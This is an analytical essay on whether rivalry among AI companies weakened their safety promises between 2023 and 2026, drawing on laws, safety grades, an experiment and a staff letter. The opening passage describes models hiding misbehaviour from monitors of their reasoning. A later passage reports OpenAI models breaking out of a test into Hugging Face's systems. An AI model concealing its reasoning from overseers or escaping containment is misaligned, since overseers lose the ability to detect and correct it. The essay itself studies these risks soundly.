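Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published a paper in July 2025 on monitoring the reasoning of AI models. Reasoning models such as o3 write out their working in ordinary language before they answer. People or other AI systems can read this text and may catch a model that is planning to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that developers could easily lose this ability. If they train a model to make its reasoning look good, it may learn to leave out signs of misbehaviour while still misbehaving. New designs might also let models reason in streams of numbers that nobody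 can read.

They asked developers to measure how readable a model's reasoning is, publish the results in system cards, and take them into account when deciding whether to train a model further or release it. If a model's reasoning became harder to read during training, for example, a company might go back to an earlier version.

Of the cooperative efforts of these years, this one could have slowed companies down the most. A model that reasons in numbers might think faster or better than one that has to use words. A company that gave up that advantage would be relying on its rivals to do the same, which is close to a prisoner's dilemma. But the paper was a recommendation by individual researchers and did not bind their employers. OpenAI published a set of tests for readability in December 2025, so at least one company acted on part of the proposal. No leading company is known to have abandoned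 readable reasoning by then. They may have been showing restraint, or the alternative may not have worked well enough to adopt.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made the most radical promise of cooperation in its 2018 charter, long before the race began. It worried that late AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

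OpenAI did not publicly invoke this promise between 2023 and 2025. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its directors discussed a merger with Anthropic after dismissing Altman. The talks arose from that leadership crisis rather than from any announcement that Anthropic was about to build AGI, and they did not lead to a merger.

It would be unfair to call this a broken promise, because OpenAI usually had the highest-scoring model and could reasonably say that no rival was about to reach AGI first. It had also reserved the right to judge which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were. Anthropic was the obvious candidate, and in March 2025 it told the White House that it expected extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, within the charter's two years, but OpenAI did not have to accept that forecast. The promise might still have eased the race if rivals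 had believed in it, but its trigger was too vague for any competitor to plan around.

### Promises that became law

Governments made some of these promises compulsory in 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. The code of practice, published three weeks earlier, explains how a company can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the law. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine violators up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue.

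The code is stricter than most frameworks that companies had written for themselves. According to METR, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. That would make it difficult to replace a number with a vague phrase, as Google DeepMind did in September 2025.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Mistral signed too, although it had never published the framework it promised at Seoul. As a French company, it faced more risk from European law than from breaking its promise to the British and South Korean governments.

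California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the company makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. These duties address several failures of the previous two years, including the missing system cards and the unexplained revisions.

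xAI's behaviour suggests that the law mattered. It updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and xAI (2025) states near the top that the new version complies with the law. This was also the one revision in Zhu's count for those years that mostly tightened commitments. It was a small revision, but xAI had been among the least careful companies when its promises were voluntary.

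The law has two weaknesses. The first is its maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that must publish a framework. A fine, like the premium that customers might pay for safety, makes care worthwhile only if it outweighs the gain from going fast. A fine this small is unlikely to do that by itself. A lawsuit could still hurt a company more than the fine, by damaging its reputation and exposing its records.

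SB 53 also largely lets each company choose the standard it must meet. A firm promise now carries more legal risk than a vague one, so companies have a new reason to write vaguely. Stelling and colleagues note that lawmakers increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable, which makes the frameworks' low scores more worrying. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect. The company blamed competition, not the law, but its lawyers would have had good reason to welcome the change.

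### What regulation does to the prediction

The 2023 warnings described what competition would do if nobody changed the incentives. Hendrycks and Tegmark themselves called for regulation. If companies take more care from 2026 onward because the law requires it, that would not refute the warnings.

The years before these laws are a better test, though not a perfect one. Biden's reporting duty was in force for part of that time, and the White House had told companies in 2023 that their commitments were a first step toward binding obligations. A company that expects regulation has a reason to behave well, either to prevent it or to influence what it requires. Without the reporting duty and the prospect of regulation, companies might have tested and promised less in 2023 and 2024, so the record probably makes unregulated competition look safer than it would have been.

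The laws also give some support to the idea of a race to the top, since California built SB 53 around the kind of document that Anthropic published first. But the state, not customers, made rivals follow the careful company.

From 2026 onward, the most informative evidence will come from precautions that the law doesn't require. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code obliges a company to let rivals test its models or to pause when competitors do not. If companies keep taking such precautions while their rivals are close behind, something other than the law is sustaining them. The 2023 warnings will look right about these voluntary precautions if companies drop them and do only what the law requires.

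## Whether rivalry caused the changes

AI companies would also have released models faster and loosened their promises if they had decided the danger was smaller, learned which tests were worth running, needed the revenue, or adjusted to a new government. Each of these causes would have had an effect that a race would not, so researchers can use the record to partly distinguish them from rivalry.

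### Four other explanations

Falling concern about AI risk may explain a few narrow changes, such as OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework, but not the general loosening. OpenAI and Anthropic both acted worried in 2025, when they activated stronger protections against biological weapons and OpenAI wrote that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats. A company in a race would accept a joint slowdown if every rival offered to take part, while one that had stopped worrying about its models would still turn it down. Both companies endorsed preparations for such a slowdown in July 2026.

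A company that had learned from experience would drop its least informative tests, replace them with better ones and readily explain why. Competition gives a company no reason to replace the tests or explain the change. Some of the record fits learning from experience, including Anthropic's account of why it moved from testing every three months to every six, and the more precise tests that OpenAI ran on o3. But xAI and Google DeepMind removed numerical limits or thresholds without replacing them with better ones, and Zhu found that companies clearly disclosed fewer of the commitments they loosened than of those they strengthened. The lesson from OpenAI's one-week test of GPT-4o was that the company needed more time, since its own testing team concluded afterward that it should not work that way again.

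The need for revenue is harder to separate from rivalry. If it were the main cause, companies that depended on investors would have taken less care over safety than companies with large profits from other businesses, regardless of how close their rivals were. OpenAI and Anthropic depended on investors, while Google and Meta had large profits from advertising. But Anthropic got the best safety grades in the comparison below and Meta got some of the worst, so financial need alone doesn't explain the differences between companies well.

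It may still explain part of what they had in common. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) reported its reviewers' view that companies could not resist "profit-driven incentives to cut corners" without independent oversight. By 2026, about 40 percent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Investors with that much at stake would press for growth even if a company had no competitors.

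The change of government in January 2025 probably did not cause the loosening, which had begun earlier. OpenAI dropped its ban on military work in January 2024 and compressed its testing of GPT-4o that May, and Anthropic loosened 47 commitments in October. In Zhu's count, Anthropic's revision under Biden had a weakening share of 82 percent, and the five revisions that companies completed under Trump in 2025 had a combined share of 75 percent. These figures don't suggest that companies loosened more readily under Trump, though one company's revision is a weak basis for comparison. The new government better explains Google's decision to drop its weapons pledge, which came two weeks after the inauguration.

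### Do companies that are behind take less care?

If fear of losing leads companies to cut corners, companies that are behind should cut more than those ahead. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, has published safety grades that allow a rough test of this.

For the first edition of the *AI Safety Index*, Future of Life Institute staff collected public evidence and survey answers on 42 indicators, ending on 27 November 2024. Seven outside experts, invited by Max Tegmark, then graded six companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They used an absolute scale from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points) and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The December 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025) used eight experts, 35 indicators and evidence up to 8 November.

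The table shows these scores alongside each company's gap to the leader on Epoch's capability index when the evidence ended. The figures come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The one exception is the gap for the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which comes from a later version of the index. Epoch dates xAI's Grok-2 to 12 December 2024, but the table counts it because xAI had offered it to some users that August.

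| Company | Points behind the leader, November 2024 | Safety score, December 2024 | Points behind the leader, November 2025 | Safety score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 1.32 (D+) | 0 | 2.31 (C+) |
| Anthropic | 2.3 | 2.13 (C) | 3.9 | 2.67 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 4.1 | 1.55 (D+) | 4.2 | 2.08 (C) |
| xAI | 6.1 | 0.75 (D-) | 2.9 | 1.17 (D) |
| Meta | 8.7 | 0.65 (F) | 17.6 | 1.10 (D) |
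| Alibaba | Not graded | Not graded | 5.1 | 0.98 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | Not graded | 5.7 | 1.02 (D) |
| Zhipu | No capability score | 1.11 (D) | 9.5 | 1.12 (D) |

At first sight, the scores support the prediction. In 2024, the three companies with the best safety scores were also the three most capable, and Meta came last on both measures. The rank correlation between safety and capability was 0.70 for the five companies with both scores in 2024 and 0.67 for all eight in 2025, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

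However, five companies are too few to support a firm conclusion. Two random orderings of five companies would agree at least as closely as the 2024 orderings about 12 percent of the time. For the same five companies in 2025, the correlation falls to 0.50, and random orderings would produce a correlation at least that high more than a fifth of the time. The December 2025 edition adds little independent evidence because it mostly graded the same companies.

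The details fit the prediction less well than the overall order does. In November 2025, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so close in capability that Epoch AI's margins of error overlapped almost completely, but xAI received a D, Anthropic a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Their positions in the race can't explain that spread. In risk assessment, the graded area most closely related to cutting corners, xAI got a D, the same as Meta, whose best model was 15 months behind the leader at the pace of progress Epoch AI measured. The managers' attitudes are a more natural explanation, since Anthropic's founders set out to build a careful company. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) likewise described "a few motivated companies" adopting stronger controls while others neglected basic ones.

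Comparing each company's score with its own earlier score removes most of the effect of culture. If falling behind makes a company careless, Meta's score should have dropped as its gap doubled, and xAI's should have risen as it caught up. Both rose by almost the same amount, 0.45 points for Meta and 0.42 for xAI. The grading changed between editions, so small differences mean little, but the scores show no sign that falling behind made Meta less careful. Meta also published its first safety framework during that year.

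The scores are also harder to interpret for Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* that it was scoring companies on habits such as self-governance and information-sharing, which are less common in Chinese business and which Chinese companies rely on less because the state already regulates AI. For the December 2025 edition, it gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation and added an expert from Beijing to the panel. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 in July to 1.02, and Zhipu's from 0.62 to 1.12, while no other company gained more than 0.32. Part of the gain may reflect real improvements, but because the scores rose so much when the instructions and panel changed, they are a poor guide to how China's companies responded to being behind.

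The index also counts many things that have little to do with haste. The 2024 edition included carbon offsets, and the December 2025 edition recorded whether companies had endorsed the institute's own statement on superintelligence. Companies that skipped the 2024 survey lost a grade step in one area, but that penalty is too small to explain OpenAI's large rise the following year.

A second measure gives a different order. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) recorded what 13 companies disclosed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were in the bottom half, as the prediction would suggest. But OpenAI and Google, two of the leaders, scored zero for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and design. Secrecy about a model's design protects a lead, so being ahead may make a company less open on this measure.

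Being ahead did not keep companies from weakening their pause commitments either. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for the next edition of the safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. The first three had the best grades. This finding could only apply to companies that had made such promises.

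### The experiment with volunteers

An experiment avoids the problems of culture and country because researchers can give every player the same rules. Fernández Domingos and Han, whose game supplied the payoffs for the two-company example, published such an experiment in July 2026. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each player ran an imaginary company and, after every round, saw the rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so nobody knew how long they had to catch up. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

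The rival's last move had the largest effect. In the full statistical model, the odds that a player went fast were about 1.9 times as high after the rival went fast as after the rival was careful. That would raise a 50 percent chance of going fast to about 65 percent. In the preregistered type of model, the ratio was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

Falling behind had a smaller and less certain effect. Among players who had both been careful in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of going fast by about a third, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of going fast to 57 percent. The estimate was just significant (p = 0.048) when the model included each player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. Among players who had just gone fast, by contrast, those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to go fast again.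 The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, is therefore stronger than its results. Players who fell behind took more risks in some situations, but Fernández Domingos and Han found this only after their registered hypotheses had failed, and they caution that the associations may not be causal.

These results make one part of the 2023 argument more plausible, because people with no special taste for risk copied a rival's haste even though a setback could cost them everything they had earned. They are weaker evidence of how strongly companies react. A company decides through boards, lawyers and safety staff, and it can talk to its rivals or lobby for common rules, which the players could not do. Also, only the player who took a risk in the game could be harmed by it, while an AI accident could hurt the public. If anything, that difference would make companies less careful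 than the players.

The two researchers acknowledge a more basic limit in the design. They varied the danger, but every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how often the same people would have gone fast alone. One of the researchers, Han, also received funding for this work from the Future of Life Institute, but the result doesn't appear designed to please a sponsor, since it failed the study's own registered tests.

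### What companies gave as the reason

Executives themselves sometimes named competitors, mostly in statements about speed. Altman promised earlier releases after DeepSeek's success and declared a "code red" after Google's, but he did not say either time that OpenAI would test less. Anthropic's February 2026 statement is more important, because the company named its competitors as the reason for withdrawing a safety commitment. OpenAI's clause about rivals is similar, but there is no public sign that the company has used it.

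Anthropic's explanation that competition changed its rules is more credible because a company founded for safety has something to lose by admitting this. But, as Arbel and Tokson pointed out, a company that wanted the change anyway can use a race as an excuse. Fidji Simo's denial that competition from Google determined the release date of GPT-5.2 is also open to doubt, since no company likes to appear rushed.

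Documents that managers wrote before they had to justify their decisions would be better evidence. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email shows that rivalry was one of OpenAI's motives before the company existed, but it predates GPT-4o by nine years, which is too early to explain how long the model was tested. The internal Microsoft email about an "absolutely fatal error" is closer in time and more direct, but it dates from the start of 2023 and helped inspire the predictions.

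Outside experts widely believe that competition is dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025. They rated 24 risks over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest expected severity, and the experts' average estimate was a 17 percent chance that it would lead to catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. Assuming practical countermeasures, the experts put five risks above 10 percent, and competitive dynamics was not one of them. These opinions about the future can't show what caused the changes of 2023 to 2025, but they suggest that the experts considered this danger more manageable than some others.

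### The letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the staff letter of 28 July 2026, comes close to showing that the competitors would all prefer to be careful together, which release dates can't show. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing it together. Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* with 1,224 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to pace development, according to Axios.

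Several signatories described the trap in their own words. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition by default rewards whoever is "willing to move fastest and accept the most risk". His colleague Leo Gao wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone. In 2023, Tegmark had only reported that unnamed leaders felt this way, but three years later a chief executive and more than a thousand employees had signed their names to that view.

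Still, the letter does not express a wish to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it asked for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary, and that one OpenAI signatory said he was not in favour of stopping. The signatories were also a small minority of staff. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, of 9.8 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind.

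The 2026 letter is weaker evidence about earlier years, because the danger had grown by then. *Racing to Ruin*, an economics paper hosted by MIT, models two firms that each keep developing whatever the other does while the risk is low compared with the profits. Once the risk is high, they face a stag hunt, in which each would stop if the other did. The letter's signatories described a stag hunt. In 2023 the same companies may still have thought the risk low enough to reject a joint halt, and we can't tell from the letter when that changed.

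Altman also said that month that OpenAI had been forced to pause its own model training after its models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. A company can evidently stop alone for a while, though OpenAI's competitors supposedly made that impossible. But OpenAI stopped only after its models had broken into another company's systems, which is the pattern Aguirre complained about in 2024.

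### Whether the calls serve the companies' interests

O'Callahan (2026), a programmer who signed the letter, mentions two common accusations in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, that the signatories wanted rules that would shut out competitors and that they were advertising how powerful their products were. He answers that he knows some of the other signatories and believes they are sincere. He is probably right about the people he knows, but employees can be sincere while their employers support the letter for commercial reasons. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

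A slowdown benefits whichever company is ahead. In the 2026 version of Epoch AI's index, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that endorsed the letter, scored about 6 points above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 above xAI's Grok 4.3. Few if any people at xAI signed. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic had also declined, days before the letter appeared, to join a separate open letter in favour of models that anyone can download. It called instead for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which developers train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one. Rules that slowed frontier development and stopped such copying would protect Anthropic's lead.

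The same pattern would also appear if the people who work with the most capable models see the most to worry about. Past behaviour helps to distinguish the two explanations. The December 2025 safety index credited Anthropic with relative support for state and international rules, and urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety laws. A company that backed binding rules before it asked for a joint slowdown is more credible than one that fought them. Even so, the letter did not commit any company to anything. Accepting inspectors, or a cap on computing power that restricted the leaders first, would be much stronger evidence because the companies would be giving something up.

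### A developer without rivals

A frontier developer without rivals would be the ideal comparison for measuring the effect of rivalry. None existed between 2023 and 2025, but a few situations came close.

OpenAI led Epoch's index alone for about a year after it released GPT-4. It had spent six months preparing that model, but it compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into a week in May 2024, soon after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had overtaken GPT-4. The timing suggests that OpenAI took more care when it had a clear lead, but William Saunders, who left in February 2024 before any competitor had caught up, described safety work that staff had repeatedly rushed to meet product dates. Either people inside OpenAI did not feel that they were a year ahead, or deadlines were enough to cause the rushing without a close rival.

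Google before ChatGPT is a better comparison. Google and DeepMind built four large language models between December 2021 and April 2022 (Gopher, GLaM, Chinchilla and PaLM), and Epoch AI lists all four as unreleased. PaLM scored only 4 points below GPT-3.5, which OpenAI was already selling to developers. Then ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, and within four months Google had opened Bard to the public. Google's culture, country and government had not changed, and it was not short of money, so none of the usual alternative explanations accounts for the change. However, ChatGPT also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot. Google might have released one as quickly if it had discovered that demand through a small trial of its own. It may also have held back its earlier models more to protect its reputation than for safety.

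Researchers could create the missing comparison at little cost by rerunning Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory game with some volunteers playing alone, who would win the same prize for reaching a fixed distance before the game ended. If those players went fast about as often as players with a rival, the prize alone would be enough to explain the haste. If they were much more careful, the difference would be the first direct measurement of how much a rival increases haste, although only for volunteers playing for points.
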